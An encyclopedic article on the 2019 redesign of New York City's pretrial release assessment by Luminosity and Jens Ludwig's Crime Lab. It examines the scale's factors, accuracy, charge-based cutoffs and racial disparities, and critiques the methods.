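# Jens Ludwig and the redesign of New York City's pretrial release assessment

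## New York's bail decision and the project to replace the 2003 assessment

The New York City Criminal Justice Agency (CJA) Release Assessment is a points scale that estimates how likely an arrested person is to attend every court date if a judge releases them before trial. CJA, a nonprofit under contract to the city, scores nearly everyone the police hold for a first court appearance and gives the result to the judge, the prosecutor and the defense. In November 2019 CJA replaced the 2003 version of the scale with one developed by Luminosity, a small firm that specializes in pretrial justice, and the University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York, led by the economist Jens Ludwig.

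### What a judge decides at arraignment

People whom the New York police arrest and hold see a judge within 24 hours. *Redesigning NYC's Pretrial Release Assessment* (ideas42, 2021) describes the judge's four options at this first appearance, called the arraignment. The judge can grant release on recognizance (ROR), which lets the person go home on a promise to return. The judge can also add conditions that cost no money, such as supervision. If the judge sets bail, a person who cannot pay it stays in jail. The fourth option is remand, which is jail until trial with no option to pay. A former Staten Island district attorney said that his prosecutors had "about 30 seconds" to come up with a bail figure.

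The legal question is the narrow one of what it will take to get this person back to court. Until the end of 2019, under the text in Justia's *Application for Securing Order; Rules of Law and Criteria Controlling Determination* (2018), judges had to weigh the restriction needed "to secure his court attendance when required." They had to consider the person's character, job and money, family ties, time in the community, criminal record and history of showing up in court, along with the strength of the evidence and the likely sentence. The list did not include whether the person might hurt somebody in the meantime, though in family violence cases judges also had to consider gun history and violated orders of protection.

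New York deliberately left danger to the public out of its bail law. The Center on the Administration of Criminal Law (2017), in *Preventive Detention in New York*, traces the decision to the late 1960s, when a state commission was rewriting the criminal procedure code. The commission proposed letting judges consider whether a defendant would be a danger to society while free. It argued mainly that judges already jailed people they feared by setting bail too high for them to pay, and that the law should make the practice explicit. Opponents, including the New York Civil Liberties Union and the Vera Institute of Justice, a research and reform group, answered that judges had no good way to tell who would commit a crime, and that the power would fall hardest on poor people and people of color. In 1969 the commission dropped the clause for fear that it would cause the whole bill to fail, and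 the code that the legislature passed in 1970 did not mention danger.

Unlike New York, 34 states and the federal government had laws on pretrial danger by 1984, and in 1987 the US Supreme Court upheld detention on that ground. Governor Andrew Cuomo proposed in 2017 that New York judges also consider danger, but the bail reform he signed in April 2019 did not include this. In *'A Confusing Mess'*, a July 2023 opinion, the Bronx judge Jeffrey Zimmerman called New York the only state where judges cannot consider community safety when they set bail. He also complained that legislators kept adding factors that closely resemble danger, such as gun use and serious harm. He treated those factors as evidence about whether someone will return to court, because the law does not let judges use them for anything else.

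The standard has remained in place since then. A 2023 amendment removed the duty to choose the "least restrictive" option, but a judge must still determine whether the person "poses a risk of flight to avoid prosecution," according to the current text in the New York State Senate's *Securing order; when required; alternatives available; standard to be applied*. In 2025 the state's highest court held that a trial judge had erred by remanding a defendant without complying with that rule. The New York State Unified Court System's *Reasons for a Securing Order* now gives judges a script for the finding. A "dangerousness standard" was still a campaign proposal in August 2026, when *Blakeman touts 'dangerousness standard' in setting bail, claiming crime is up* (Fanelli, 2026) covered a rally by the Republican candidate for governor.

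Under this law, a prediction tool should predict missed court dates, not new arrests. The law also limits how much such a tool can help judges. The Center on the Administration of Criminal Law cites interviews from 2010 in which Human Rights Watch found evidence that New York judges used high bail to hold people they thought dangerous. Even an accurate appearance score would not help a judge assess that danger.

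### CJA and the 2003 assessment

CJA's interviews go back to the Manhattan Bail Project, which the Vera Institute and the city's criminal courts began in 1961. The project used a questionnaire about defendants' community ties to find good candidates for release without bail, and about 25,000 people were released over its four years. Reformers reported that people released on Vera's recommendation missed court less often than people out on ordinary bail, but Vera had picked people it expected to return, which may explain some of the difference. CJA opened in 1973 as a permanent agency on the same model, originally called the Pretrial Services Agency.

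The New York City Criminal Justice Agency (CJA) was conducting over 200,000 interviews a year at the time of the redesign, according to its own *Key Partners in the Release Assessment Update Process*. Interviewers ask about home, work and family, try to verify the answers, and add the person's criminal and court history. CJA also reminds released people of their court dates, helps families pay bail and runs supervised release programs.

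The 2003 assessment boiled all this down to six questions, which Luminosity and the University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York (2020), in *Updating the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Release Assessment*, list in their technical report:

- Does the person have a working phone?
- Does the person report an address in the New York City area?
- Is the person in work, school or training full time?
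- Does the person expect someone to come to the arraignment?
- Is the person's record free of bench warrants, the arrest orders that courts issue when someone misses a date?
- Is the person free of other open cases?

CJA weighted the answers by how strongly each one was associated with missed court dates, and some weights also depended on whether it could verify the answer. Totals ran from -13 to +12, and a higher total meant a better chance of returning to court. People with 7 points or more were "Recommended for ROR," those with 3 to 6 were "Moderate risk for ROR," and those with 2 or fewer were "Not recommended for ROR." CJA also put some people in the last group as a matter of policy, such as those with an active warrant or a bail-jumping charge. It made no recommendation in murder and escape cases.

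The two research teams checked this scale against about 70,600 arrests from 2014 whose cases continued past arraignment. They counted a failure to appear (FTA) when a person missed a required date and the court issued a bench warrant without putting it on hold. The old scale had some predictive value, with FTA rates among released people ranging from 39.1% at a score of -12 to 4.8% at +12. The strongest single factor was a record free of warrants, and the weakest was expecting someone at the arraignment. The scale's AUC was 0.670, which means a randomly chosen person who missed court had a 67% chance of having a riskier score than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

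The recommendations were the bigger problem. CJA recommended ROR for 34.8% of people, rated 18.8% a moderate risk and recommended against ROR for 46.4%. Judges granted ROR to 65.4% at arraignment. Another 18.4% were released later, so 83.8% were free at some point before their cases ended. Even if judges followed every favorable recommendation, about three in ten people received ROR without one.

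Among released people in the "not recommended" group, 20.0% missed court and the rest attended every date. The share missing court would probably have been somewhat higher if everyone in the group had been released, since judges chose whom to let out. Still, the label is not much of a guide, because it covers nearly half of all defendants and most of those released return to court.

| 2014 arrests | Recommended for ROR | Granted ROR at arraignment | Never released before case ended | FTA rate if released |
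|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 34.8% | 65.4% | 16.2% | 13.0% |
| Misdemeanor | 36.3% | 77.3% | 10.7% | 13.7% |
| Nonviolent felony | 28.1% | 45.7% | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Violent felony | 38.5% | 33.9% | 27.7% | 9.7% |
| Black | 31.7% | 62.7% | 18.1% | 14.5% |
| Hispanic | 35.6% | 66.2% | 15.6% | 12.6% |
| White | 41.1% | 70.3% | 12.7% | 9.9% |
| Female | 40.7% | 79.9% | 10.0% | 12.6% |
| Male | 33.6% | 62.3% | 17.5% | 13.0% |

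The 2003 scale took no account of the charge, and people facing violent felonies received favorable recommendations slightly more often than people facing misdemeanors. Judges strongly favored people facing misdemeanors. People facing violent felonies also had the lowest FTA rate, which seems inconsistent with Zimmerman's reading of the statute, under which dangerous people are less likely to return. But judges released fewer of them and were less likely to grant them ROR, so the FTA rates are not fully comparable.

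The White-Black gap was wider in CJA's favorable recommendations (9.4 percentage points) than in judges' decisions to release defendants on their own recognizance (7.6 points). Failure-to-appear rates also differed by race, so the gap alone does not show that CJA gave different scores to Black and White defendants who were equally likely to return to court.

### The project and the people behind it

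The city wanted fewer people in jail. Its Independent Budget Office counted 49,786 people who went to jail in 2016 because they did not make bail. That April the city announced plans for a new risk assessment tool, and an updated tool for judges later became the first strategy in *Smaller Safer Fairer*, the Mayor's Office's plan for closing the Rikers Island jails. The Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice, which holds CJA's contract, sponsored the work, and it ran from about 2017 to 2019. New York University's law school hosted a panel on "launching" the new instrument in September 2017, two years before the launch.

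Marie VanNostrand, who spoke on that panel, leads Luminosity, a firm that did research behind New Jersey's bail reform. She had also helped develop the Public Safety Assessment, a risk tool that 38 jurisdictions were using by 2017. Crime Lab New York contributed data scientists with a background in machine learning. The two teams searched the same records for predictors separately, then built one model together, a simple points scale.

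ideas42, a nonprofit design firm that applies behavioral science, took on the printed form. Its staff interviewed 21 judges, nine prosecutors and five defense attorneys, and concluded that judges might ignore the old form altogether, or read it and disregard the recommendation. Judges told the interviewers that they looked at the form for its facts. When the interviewers asked one judge how likely a person's return should be to justify ROR, the answer was "I have never thought about it that way." If that judge was typical, a more accurate score would change little unless the form changed too.

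Ludwig headed one of the two organizations that led the development, but it is unclear how much of the design was his own. Luminosity and the University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York name him as the leader of Crime Lab New York, as does *CJA's Updated Release Assessment* (Peterson, 2020), a brief by CJA's research director. An appendix to the technical report credits a team of Crime Lab data scientists with the hands-on work. It includes a short biography of VanNostrand, but its entry on the Crime Lab does not name Ludwig. The University of Chicago Crime Lab also lists the tool on its website, in *New York City Criminal Justice Agency Release Assessment* (2020). None of these accounts ties Ludwig personally to any factor, weight or cutoff.

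A seven-member Research Advisory Council reviewed the methods and results and could ask for more analysis. Its members were:

- Geoffrey Barnes, director of criminology for the Western Australian police
- Michael Kearns, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania
- Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell
- Kristian Lum, lead statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group
- Ojmarrh Mitchell, a criminologist at Arizona State University
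- Vincent Southerland, a former public defender who ran New York University's Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law
- Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a University of Utah computer scientist and board member of the state's ACLU

The New York City Criminal Justice Agency (CJA) calls the council independent on *Release Assessment*, its public page about the tool. That is mostly accurate, but Kleinberg already had a connection to the Crime Lab's side, having written *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), on bail judges, with Ludwig and others. The members held varied views of release assessments, and according to the technical report, serving on the council was not an endorsement of the tool, so Lum's and Southerland's membership is not evidence that they supported it.

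The partners also held a public meeting at the start, and CJA met with 16 organizations that serve people who have been arrested. Peterson credits those meetings with changes to the form, the interview and CJA's services. For example, CJA stopped using the word "defendant" on the form and changed how interviewers introduce themselves. Peterson reports no change to the factors or the points.

The project aimed to keep court appearance rates as high as they were, reduce pretrial detention where possible, and reduce racial and other disparities. The first two goals conflict because each additional release brings some chance of a missed court date.

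### The 2019 bail law and the switch

In 2019, with the revision nearly complete, the legislature passed a reform ending money bail for most misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies. In those cases a judge must release the person on their own recognizance unless that would not reasonably assure their return, and even then can add only nonmonetary conditions. The reform also replaced the old statute's references to job, family ties and length of residence with the vaguer "activities and history."

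The reform also set rules for assessment tools, listed in the New York State Senate's *Pretrial services agencies* (2020). A tool's results must be free from discrimination by race, national origin, sex or any other protected class. The tool must be "empirically validated and regularly revalidated," and anyone may request the studies and the underlying data, with personal details removed. The section doesn't specify a test for discrimination, and an algorithm's fairness can be measured in many ways, so the partners had to choose their own test. It also doesn't define "regularly." CJA published Kitzmiller and Gewirtz's *Validation of the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Pretrial Release Assessment* (2025) five and a half years after the tool's debut.

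CJA introduced the new assessment in Manhattan on November 12, 2019, followed by Brooklyn on November 18, the Bronx on November 20, Queens on November 25 and Staten Island on December 2. Judges had at most seven weeks with the tool before the bail law took effect on January 1, 2020, which makes it very hard to separate the effects of the tool and the law. CJA then suspended its assessments on March 17 because of the pandemic. The technical report came out in June 2020, seven months after the Manhattan launch.

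## How the score was built and tested

CJA started with the record of every arrest from 2009 through 2015 in which the police held the person for arraignment. The city's Department of Correction added jail records, and a state agency added criminal histories and replaced names with codes. The result was 1,854,824 records, one for each arrest, so a person arrested five times appears five times.

The two research teams removed 221,643 duplicate or incomplete records, leaving about 1.6 million. They then removed 616,425 cases that ended at arraignment, since those people had no later court date to miss, and 16,587 in which the top charge was below a misdemeanor or of unknown severity. That left 1,000,169 arrests. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency's *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* says the tool is based on an analysis of 1.6 million cases, which somewhat overstates the sample,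 since the teams removed more than a third of those cases before modeling began.

A model usually looks better on the data used to fit it than on new data, so the teams split the arrests into five subsets with separate jobs:

| Subset | Arrests | Arrest years | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 363,732 | 2009–2013 | Building candidate models |
| Imputation | 363,882 | 2009–2013 | Estimating what detained people would have done if released |
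| Test | 70,597 | 2014 | Evaluating candidate models |
| Validation | 70,250 | 2014 | Computing final performance figures |
| 2015 | 131,708 | 2015 | None |

The researchers left out cases from 2015 because their records covered those cases for only six months past the end of the year, compared with 18 months for earlier cases. Some people would have missed court after the records ended.

### What counts as missing court

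A failure to appear (FTA) required a bench warrant that the court had not stayed (put on hold). One missed hearing was enough, so somebody who overslept and came in the next morning counted the same as somebody who left the country, provided the court issued the warrant. The teams followed each case until the court resolved all the charges or the 18 months ran out.

In 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, a reform group, came out against pretrial risk assessment tools. Its paper that year, *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, opens by arguing that bail originally existed to stop people from fleeing prosecution, but the tools cannot tell people who flee from people who miss an appointment. The paper cites data showing that only 3% of released people charged with felonies fail to appear and are still missing a year later. Far more people miss a court date because of work,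 child care, transportation or unstable housing, and many are very poor. Among people with one arrest in the previous year, 36% had incomes below $10,000.

Five months before that paper came out, Luminosity and the University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York had written that their data did not allow a finer measure. They could not count stayed warrants or separate out people who came back on their own soon after a missed hearing. This explains the choice but doesn't really answer the objection, which has some force in New York, where the statute concerns flight "to avoid prosecution." Leaving out stayed warrants probably removes some of the more forgivable absences, but the published figures don't show how many of the roughly 7,400 FTAs among scored people in the test subset involved flight.

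How much this matters depends on how the judge uses the score. The court has a real interest in people showing up, and a high chance of a missed date is a good reason for a reminder call but a much weaker reason for jail.

### From 2,000 candidate factors to eight

The two teams then worked separately for several months, looking for predictors in the train subset. They drew on past convictions, past bench warrants, pending cases, and the answers about home, work and phone from CJA's interview. They did not use the current charge, age, race or sex.

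There are many ways to measure each of these. A count of misdemeanor convictions can cover one year or five, and it can include every misdemeanor or only thefts. The time since the last conviction might work better than any count. Variations like these produced about 2,000 candidate factors. The teams checked how strongly each one was associated with FTA, kept the strongest, and then tried them in combination, because two factors that predict well separately may provide the same information. Each team finished with eight to ten factors.

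The two lists had a lot in common. Both included the number of past events and how recent they were. The 2003 assessment had included neither, recording only whether a person had ever had a warrant. The teams combined their findings, took advice from the Research Advisory Council, and settled on eight factors. They left out employment and whether a person expected someone at the arraignment.

The Crime Lab led the fitting of the final model, and Luminosity checked the results. They chose logistic regression over a machine-learning method such as a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, even though Ludwig's own research on bail judges uses machine learning. They wanted the score to be transparent, so that judges and defendants could see each factor and its weight, challenge an answer, and correct the score during the arraignment. This is possible with a points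 scale but mostly not with a random forest. The technical report gives no accuracy figure for a random forest on the same data, so it is impossible to say how much accuracy, if any, they gave up.

Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of answers into a probability:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_{ij})}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the estimated chance that person $i$ misses court, $x_{ij}$ is 1 if answer $j$ applies to that person and 0 if not, and $\beta_j$ is the weight, or coefficient, for that answer. The Crime Lab used a version with L2 regularization, which in its standard form picks the coefficients that minimize

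$$-\sum_i \left[ y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \right] + \lambda \sum_j \beta_j^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the person did miss court. The first part penalizes bad predictions. The second penalizes large coefficients, more heavily as $\lambda$ grows, which helps to keep a model from chasing quirks in its training data. With hundreds of thousands of arrests and so few factors there was not much danger of that, and Luminosity got nearly identical results from ordinary logistic regression.

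The teams also sorted counts into categories, because the first event matters more than the second and a plain count would have given each event the same weight. Among released people with no bench warrant in the past five years, 11.3% missed court. The rate was 23.2% for those with one warrant and 27.6% for those with two.

### From coefficients to points

The coefficient for a warrant in the past year was 0.738. With all other answers equal, someone with such a warrant has odds of missing court about 2.1 times ($e^{0.738}$) those of someone with no warrant in five years. To make the sum easy to do by hand, the teams scaled the coefficients up and rounded them to whole numbers. Multiplying by 8 comes close to what they did: 0.738 becomes 5.9, which rounds to 6, and 0.544 becomes 4.4, which rounds to 4.

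Long residence was the only answer that lowered the risk, so it first came out at -1. Court staff and others the teams consulted thought subtraction alone would be easier to check than a mix of adding and subtracting. The teams therefore added a point to all three address answers, which made long residence worth 0. Everyone starts at 25 points, and the largest possible deductions total 25.

| Factor | Answer | Coefficient | Points lost | FTA rate among released people, 2014 test subset |
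|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last bench warrant | Within the past year | 0.738 | 6 | 30.5% |
| | 1–2 years ago | 0.544 | 4 | 23.9% |
| | 2–5 years ago | 0.395 | 3 | 18.3% |
| Two or more bench warrants in last 5 years | Yes | 0.179 | 2 | 29.9% |
| Misdemeanor or felony conviction in last year | Yes | 0.213 | 2 | 24.3% |
| Misdemeanor convictions in last 3 years | 1 | 0.097 | 1 | 17.3% |
| | 2 | 0.194 | 2 | 19.7% |
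| | 3 or more | 0.291 | 3 | 28.9% |
| Felony convictions in last 10 years | 1 or more | 0.128 | 1 | 17.3% |
| Pending cases | 1 or more | 0.308 | 3 | 19.0% |
| Time at last two addresses | No address | 0.477 | 5 | 29.4% |
| | Less than 3 years | 0.181 | 2 | 16.9% |
| | 3 years or more | -0.146 | 0 | 11.6% |
| Reachable by phone | No | 0.455 | 3 | 21.5% |

The rounding of coefficients into points is a little odd. A pending case has a coefficient of 0.308 and having no phone has one of 0.455, yet both lower the score by 3 points, and no single multiplier with ordinary rounding can produce that result. A coefficient of 0.179 became 2 points, while one of 0.181 became 1 (before the shift for addresses). The teams cite a published method for scaling and rounding and say they used "a variant" of it, but they do not describe the variant. The effect is only a point here and there, though one point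 can move someone across a cutoff.

Some events lower the score twice. A misdemeanor conviction from six months ago takes off 2 points because it falls within the last year, and 1 more because it is a misdemeanor from the last three years. Two warrants take off 8 points if the latest is recent. People also lose points for circumstances that reflect poverty more than defiance, as the Pretrial Justice Institute would expect. For example, someone with no record who lacks an address and a phone scores 17.

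CJA's guide gives the detailed rules. The score counts only New York State history and excludes sealed cases. Several warrants issued on the same day count as one. Pending cases must come from an arrest in the last five years, and they include cases the court has adjourned with a view to dismissal. A household member's phone counts, as does an address outside the city, and it no longer matters whether CJA can verify either answer. CJA also ignores certain old marijuana convictions, which the legislature ordered expunged after the teams had finished the model. The teams estimate that this changes the recommendation in less than 1% of cases.

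A person with a phone and no convictions that count might have a pending case, a single warrant from 18 months ago, and less than three years in total at the last two addresses. The warrant takes off 4 points, the pending case 3 and the addresses 2, which leaves a score of 16. The 2019 form listed the chance of attending every court date as 76 in 100 for scores of 16 to 18. If the warrant had been only 6 months old, it would have taken off 6 points and the score would have been 14.

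### Appearance rates for people who never left jail

The teams based that 76 on actual attendance rather than the regression formula. They merged the test and validation subsets and calculated, for each score, the share of people arrested in 2014 who attended every court date. They then grouped the scores into ten ranges, partly because some scores had few people. Grouping also hides a few irregularities, such as a slightly better rate at 23 points (89.7%) than at 24 (88.3%).

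People held in jail until their cases end can't miss court. Leaving them out would make the rates look too good, since judges tend to hold the people they consider riskier. The teams instead imputed what each detained person would have done if released. They did this with a second model, built on the imputation subset, that used all the information in the dataset and not just the eight factors. They then averaged those estimates with the real outcomes of people who were released.

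Imputed outcomes hardly affect the rates at the top of the scale. Comparing the technical report's counts of released people with its counts of everyone suggests that about 94% of people with a score of 25 were released before their cases ended. Only about 44% of people with scores of 8 or lower were, so a model imputed most of the outcomes behind their published rates. For scores of 7 and 8, 62.8% of released people in the test subset attended every court date, while the rate for everyone, including imputed outcomes, was 56.8%.

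Imputation assumes that detained people would have come to court at the same rate as released people with the same recorded characteristics. This assumption fails if judges acted on information that affects attendance but isn't in the dataset, such as what a lawyer told the court about the person's plans. If half the people at a given score were detained and the model overestimated their attendance by 10 percentage points, the published rate for that score would be 5 points too high. At a score of 25, where about 6% stayed in jail, the same error would raise the rate by about 0.6 points. The model could also underestimate attendance, especially if judges detained people they thought dangerous who would have come to court reliably.

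Some of the people who were released had paid bail or were under supervision, and they might have attended court less reliably if released on only a promise to return. CJA's guide nonetheless presents the rate as what to expect under ROR. The sample form from 2020 also wrongly describes its figure as the rate for "those released with this score," because the calculation included people who were never released.

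### A small gain in accuracy

The teams measured accuracy only on released people, using the 57,695 in the test subset whose interviews were complete enough to score. The 2019 assessment had an AUC of .677, against .670 for the 2003 assessment. The difference is statistically significant but tiny. Out of 1,000 random pairs of one person who missed court and one who did not, the 2019 assessment ranks about seven more pairs correctly than the 2003 assessment.

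That is a small gain from 2,000 candidate factors. One likely reason is that about 41% of the released people had a perfect 25, so their scores don't distinguish between them. Of this group, 6.6% missed court, compared with 4.8% of those with the best score on the 2003 scale, who made up about 4% of released people. The new scale spreads people out more at the high-risk end, where the FTA rate reaches 47.3% at a score of 3, but that figure comes from 55 people, 26 of whom missed court.

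The teams had reserved the validation subset for final performance figures, but they computed both AUCs on the test subset, which they had set aside for evaluating candidate models. If they used the test results to choose among versions of the new scale, its AUC of .677 is slightly too high, while the old scale's AUC doesn't have this bias. The bias is probably very small with a model this simple, but so is the gap of .007 between the scales. Computing both AUCs on the untouched validation subset would have resolved whether the bias explains the gap.

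The comparison of individual factors also contains a small error. The teams measured the strength of each factor with phi, a correlation for categorical variables on which 0 means no association. They report that seven of the eight new factors scored .100 or higher, but their appendix shows six, with address history at .097. The strongest new factor, the time since the last warrant, still has a higher phi than the strongest old one (.195 versus .161).

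Whether .677 is good enough depends on the standard applied. The Pretrial Justice Institute notes that many fields regard anything under .7 as poor, and it rejects the lower standard that some researchers accept in criminal justice. It reports .644 for the appearance scale of the Public Safety Assessment, which VanNostrand helped develop. New York's figure is respectable by comparison, although the two come from different populations.

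### What happened after the launch

Peterson reported the first results from real use, based on 18,161 released people from the tool's first four months. Court attendance fell at every step down the scale, from 97.7% at a score of 25 to 36.1% at scores of 0 to 3. But about 60% of all cases were still open when the pandemic interrupted the courts, so some of these people still had court dates ahead, and Peterson expected attendance rates to drop.

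The proper revalidation did not come until May 2025, when Kitzmiller and Gewirtz tested the tool on cases from 2022 and 2023. CJA, which runs the tool, also published this evaluation of it. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025), a study of judges' decisions by the research group Data Collaborative for Justice, gives the revalidation's AUC as .796. Among released people whom the tool had recommended for release on their own recognizance, 90% attended every court date.

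A rise in AUC from .677 to .796 is very large for a scale whose points had not changed, and Goh and colleagues don't explain it. Part of the reason may be a change in who was released. AUC tends to rise as a group becomes more varied, because it is easier to rank a very reliable person against a very unreliable one than to rank two people in the middle. People with scores of 11 or lower made up 4.2% of those released in the 2014 test subset and 9.5% in Peterson's sample, which mostly postdates the bail reform. If that pattern continued, it would have raised the AUC even if nobody's behavior had changed.

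The scores also seem to have become more informative in themselves. In March 2026 CJA replaced the rates printed on the form, as it had said it would in the New York City Criminal Justice Agency's *Release Assessment Validation Plan* once it had enough data. The new rates are higher at the top of the scale and much lower at the bottom:

| Score | 2014, released people only | 2014, with imputed outcomes (basis of the 2019 form) | First four months of use, many cases unfinished | Form since March 2026 |
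|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 93.4% | 93.0% | 97.7% | 96% |
| 23–24 | 90.1% | 89.1% | 95.2% | 93% |
| 21–22 | 88.0% | 86.8% | 93.9% | 89% |
| 19–20 | 83.3% | 82.3% | 90.1% | 83% |
| 16–18 | 77.2% | 76.3% | 83.5% | 72% |
| 12–15 | 73.2% | 71.0% | 75.7% | 62% |
| 9–11 | 68.6% | 63.0% | 61.6% | 48% |
| 7–8 | 62.8% | 56.8% | 52.9% | 42% |
| 4–6 | 59.4% | 49.9% | 44.6% | 33% |
| 0–3 | 49.1% | 41.7% | 36.1% | 30% |

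For scores of 11 or less, the 2026 rates are 12 to 17 points lower than the original ones, even though the teams had already reduced the original rates for low scores to allow for detained people. In the original imputation, the second model may have overestimated attendance among the people judges were holding. It is also possible that people with long records became less likely to attend after the pandemic, or that the courts began issuing warrants more readily. The published figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, and CJA's guide says only that the new rates come from "historical data," without specifying whether they include imputed outcomes.

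The New York City Criminal Justice Agency's *Updating the Data* (2026) gives accuracy and fairness as the reasons for the refresh. The refresh was overdue, since Kitzmiller and Gewirtz had found that fewer than half of people with scores of 11 or lower attended every court date in 2022 and 2023, yet until March 2026 judges saw a rate of 63 in 100 for a score of 10. They now see 48 in 100. CJA did not change the points or the recommendation cutoffs, so the person with the 18-month-old warrant still scores 16 and gets the same recommendation, now with a printed rate of 72 in 100.

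## How scores become recommendations, and the effect on racial disparities

The two teams considered printing only a person's score and the corresponding appearance rate, such as a score of 16 and a rate of 72 in 100, without a recommendation on release. But most of the judges and court staff they consulted wanted an explicit recommendation, which CJA had given since the 1960s. The teams therefore had to decide how likely a person should be to return to court to justify ROR.

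### Matching the number of missed court dates

Luminosity and the University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York used a rule called FTA matching, which recommends ROR for as many people as possible without raising the projected number of missed appearances above the number observed before. They counted 7,510 FTAs in the 2014 test subset, of which 5,648 were in misdemeanor cases, 1,274 in nonviolent felony cases and 588 in violent felony cases. For misdemeanors, recommending ROR only at scores of 24 and 25 gave a projected 1,437 FTAs, far fewer than the number observed. A cutoff of 5 gave 7,001, which was too many. The teams chose a cutoff of 12, which gave 5,836.

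The projected number of FTAs is 188 more than the observed number, or about 3%. The teams imposed a strict ceiling only for violent felonies. A cutoff of 13 would probably have matched better, since the technical report's figures imply that people with misdemeanor charges and a score of exactly 12 account for about 230 of the projected FTAs. Without them, the projection drops to about 5,600. The teams don't explain why they preferred 12. All three of their final cutoffs fall at the edge of a score range printed on the form, so they may have chosen them partly for convenience.

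The tool could recommend ROR for 89% of people without increasing missed court dates, although judges had released only 84% before their cases ended, because it would change who was released. In 2014 judges kept about 6% of people with a perfect score of 25 in jail, while releasing 2,401 people in the test subset with scores of 11 or lower, 35% of whom missed court. Jailing one person from the low-scoring group would prevent as many missed dates as releasing about five people with a 25 would add.

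However, the projection counts missed court dates (FTAs) among people recommended for ROR and compares them with FTAs among everyone released in 2014. This comparison is fair only if judges jail everyone not recommended for ROR. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency (CJA) doesn't want that, and in its guide it suggests supervised release or other conditions for people in the lowest category. If judges followed every ROR recommendation and also kept releasing the same low scorers as in 2014, the low scorers alone would add about 830 FTAs, or 11% of the original total. The technical report's statement that the new recommendations come "without an increase in FTAs" is therefore too strong.

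### Why the cutoff depends on the charge

The teams first considered a single cutoff for all charges. It would have kept the total number of FTAs about the same but changed which cases they came from. Projected FTAs fell by 6% (roughly 340) for misdemeanors but rose by 22% (roughly 280) for nonviolent felonies and 41% (roughly 240) for violent felonies. The teams rejected the single cutoff and matched each level of charge severity separately, which gave cutoffs of 12, 16 and 19.

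| Score | Misdemeanor | Nonviolent felony | Violent felony | Appearance rate on the form since March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19–25 | ROR | ROR | ROR | 83 to 96 in 100 |
| 16–18 | ROR | ROR | Consider all options | 72 in 100 |
| 12–15 | ROR | Consider all options | Consider all options | 62 in 100 |
| 0–11 | ROR not recommended | ROR not recommended | ROR not recommended | 30 to 48 in 100 |

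"Consider all options" means that some people in the group may be suitable for ROR and others may need supervision or other conditions. The person from the previous section with a score of 16 gets an ROR recommendation if charged with shoplifting and "Consider all options" if charged with a violent felony.

People facing violent felony charges miss court least (9.7%, against 13.7% for misdemeanors), yet they face the strictest cutoff. The current form recommends ROR for someone with a misdemeanor charge and a 62% chance of attending every date, but not for someone with a violent felony charge and a 72% chance. Goh and colleagues point out that people facing violent felonies have better attendance even after controlling for other factors, both in New York and nationally. They say the cutoffs reflect an assumption that judges will want more certainty before releasing someone on a violent charge.

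FTA matching builds that assumption into its target, the observed number of FTAs for each type of charge. Judges never released 27.7% of people facing violent felonies, compared with 10.7% of people facing misdemeanors. That kept the observed number of FTAs in violent cases low, so matching it required a high cutoff. The more people judges had detained on a given type of charge, the stricter the new tool became for that charge. If some of those judges were detaining people because they thought them dangerous, part of that practice carried over into the tool.

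The teams reply that the bail law lets judges consider the charges. The 2019 reform also kept bail available for most violent felonies. A recommendation may therefore legally depend on the charge, but that doesn't mean a violent charge should count against somebody when the question is whether they will return to court. A better defense is that judges chose whom to release, so the 9.7% may be too low for the group as a whole. That is a reason for some caution, but it doesn't justify a cutoff seven points higher on its own.

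The teams projected that, under the stricter cutoff for violent felonies, 76.4% of people facing those charges would get an ROR recommendation, 17.8% would fall in the middle category and 5.8% in the lowest. If the misdemeanor cutoff were applied to the same people, 94.2% would get an ROR recommendation, slightly more than the 93.6% of people facing misdemeanors who would get one.

### Why ROR recommendations rose from 35% to 88%

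The 2003 assessment recommended ROR for 34.8% of people in the test subset, and the 2019 assessment would have recommended it for 88.4%. Excluding expunged marijuana convictions raises the second figure to 89.0%. The technical report presents this as one way the new tool outperforms the old one. It doesn't check how the old scale would have performed with a lower cutoff, but its appendices list the number of released people and FTAs at every score on both scales, which is enough for a rough calculation.

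| Scale and cutoff | Share of released people at or above the cutoff | Share of them who missed court |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 scale, 7 and above (the cutoff CJA used) | 39.7% | 6.4% |
| 2019 scale, 25 only | 41.4% | 6.6% |
| 2003 scale, -5 and above | 89.6% | 11.1% |
| 2019 scale, 16 and above | 89.2% | 10.8% |

Lowering the old cutoff from 7 to -5 would have covered about as many people as the new scale does at 16, with nearly the same FTA rate. The new scale's advantage is about 200 fewer missed appearances among more than 51,000 released people. If the teams had kept the old standard of caution, the new scale would have covered about 41% of released people, compared with 40% under the old one.

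Most of the change came from the cutoff, and very little from better prediction. The calculation covers only released people and uses one cutoff for all charges, but the gap between 35% and 88% is far too large for those limits to explain. CJA could have made most of this change at any time by moving the cutoff on its old form. The project added an explicit argument for where the cutoff should be.

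### Racial gaps in the recommendations

Race was not an input to the score, but the score could still be unfair because past warrants, convictions and unstable housing can be more common in one group than another. To check, the teams used the race and ethnicity that people reported in their CJA interviews. On the Research Advisory Council's advice, they grouped people as a court would probably see them, so Black Hispanic people were counted as Black.

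| 2014 test subset | 2003 assessment | 2019 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended for ROR: Black | 31.7% | 86.6% |
| Recommended for ROR: Hispanic | 35.6% | 89.6% |
| Recommended for ROR: White | 41.1% | 90.9% |
| False positive rate: Black | 42.0% | 3.6% |
| False positive rate: Hispanic | 36.6% | 3.0% |
| False positive rate: White | 26.6% | 2.7% |

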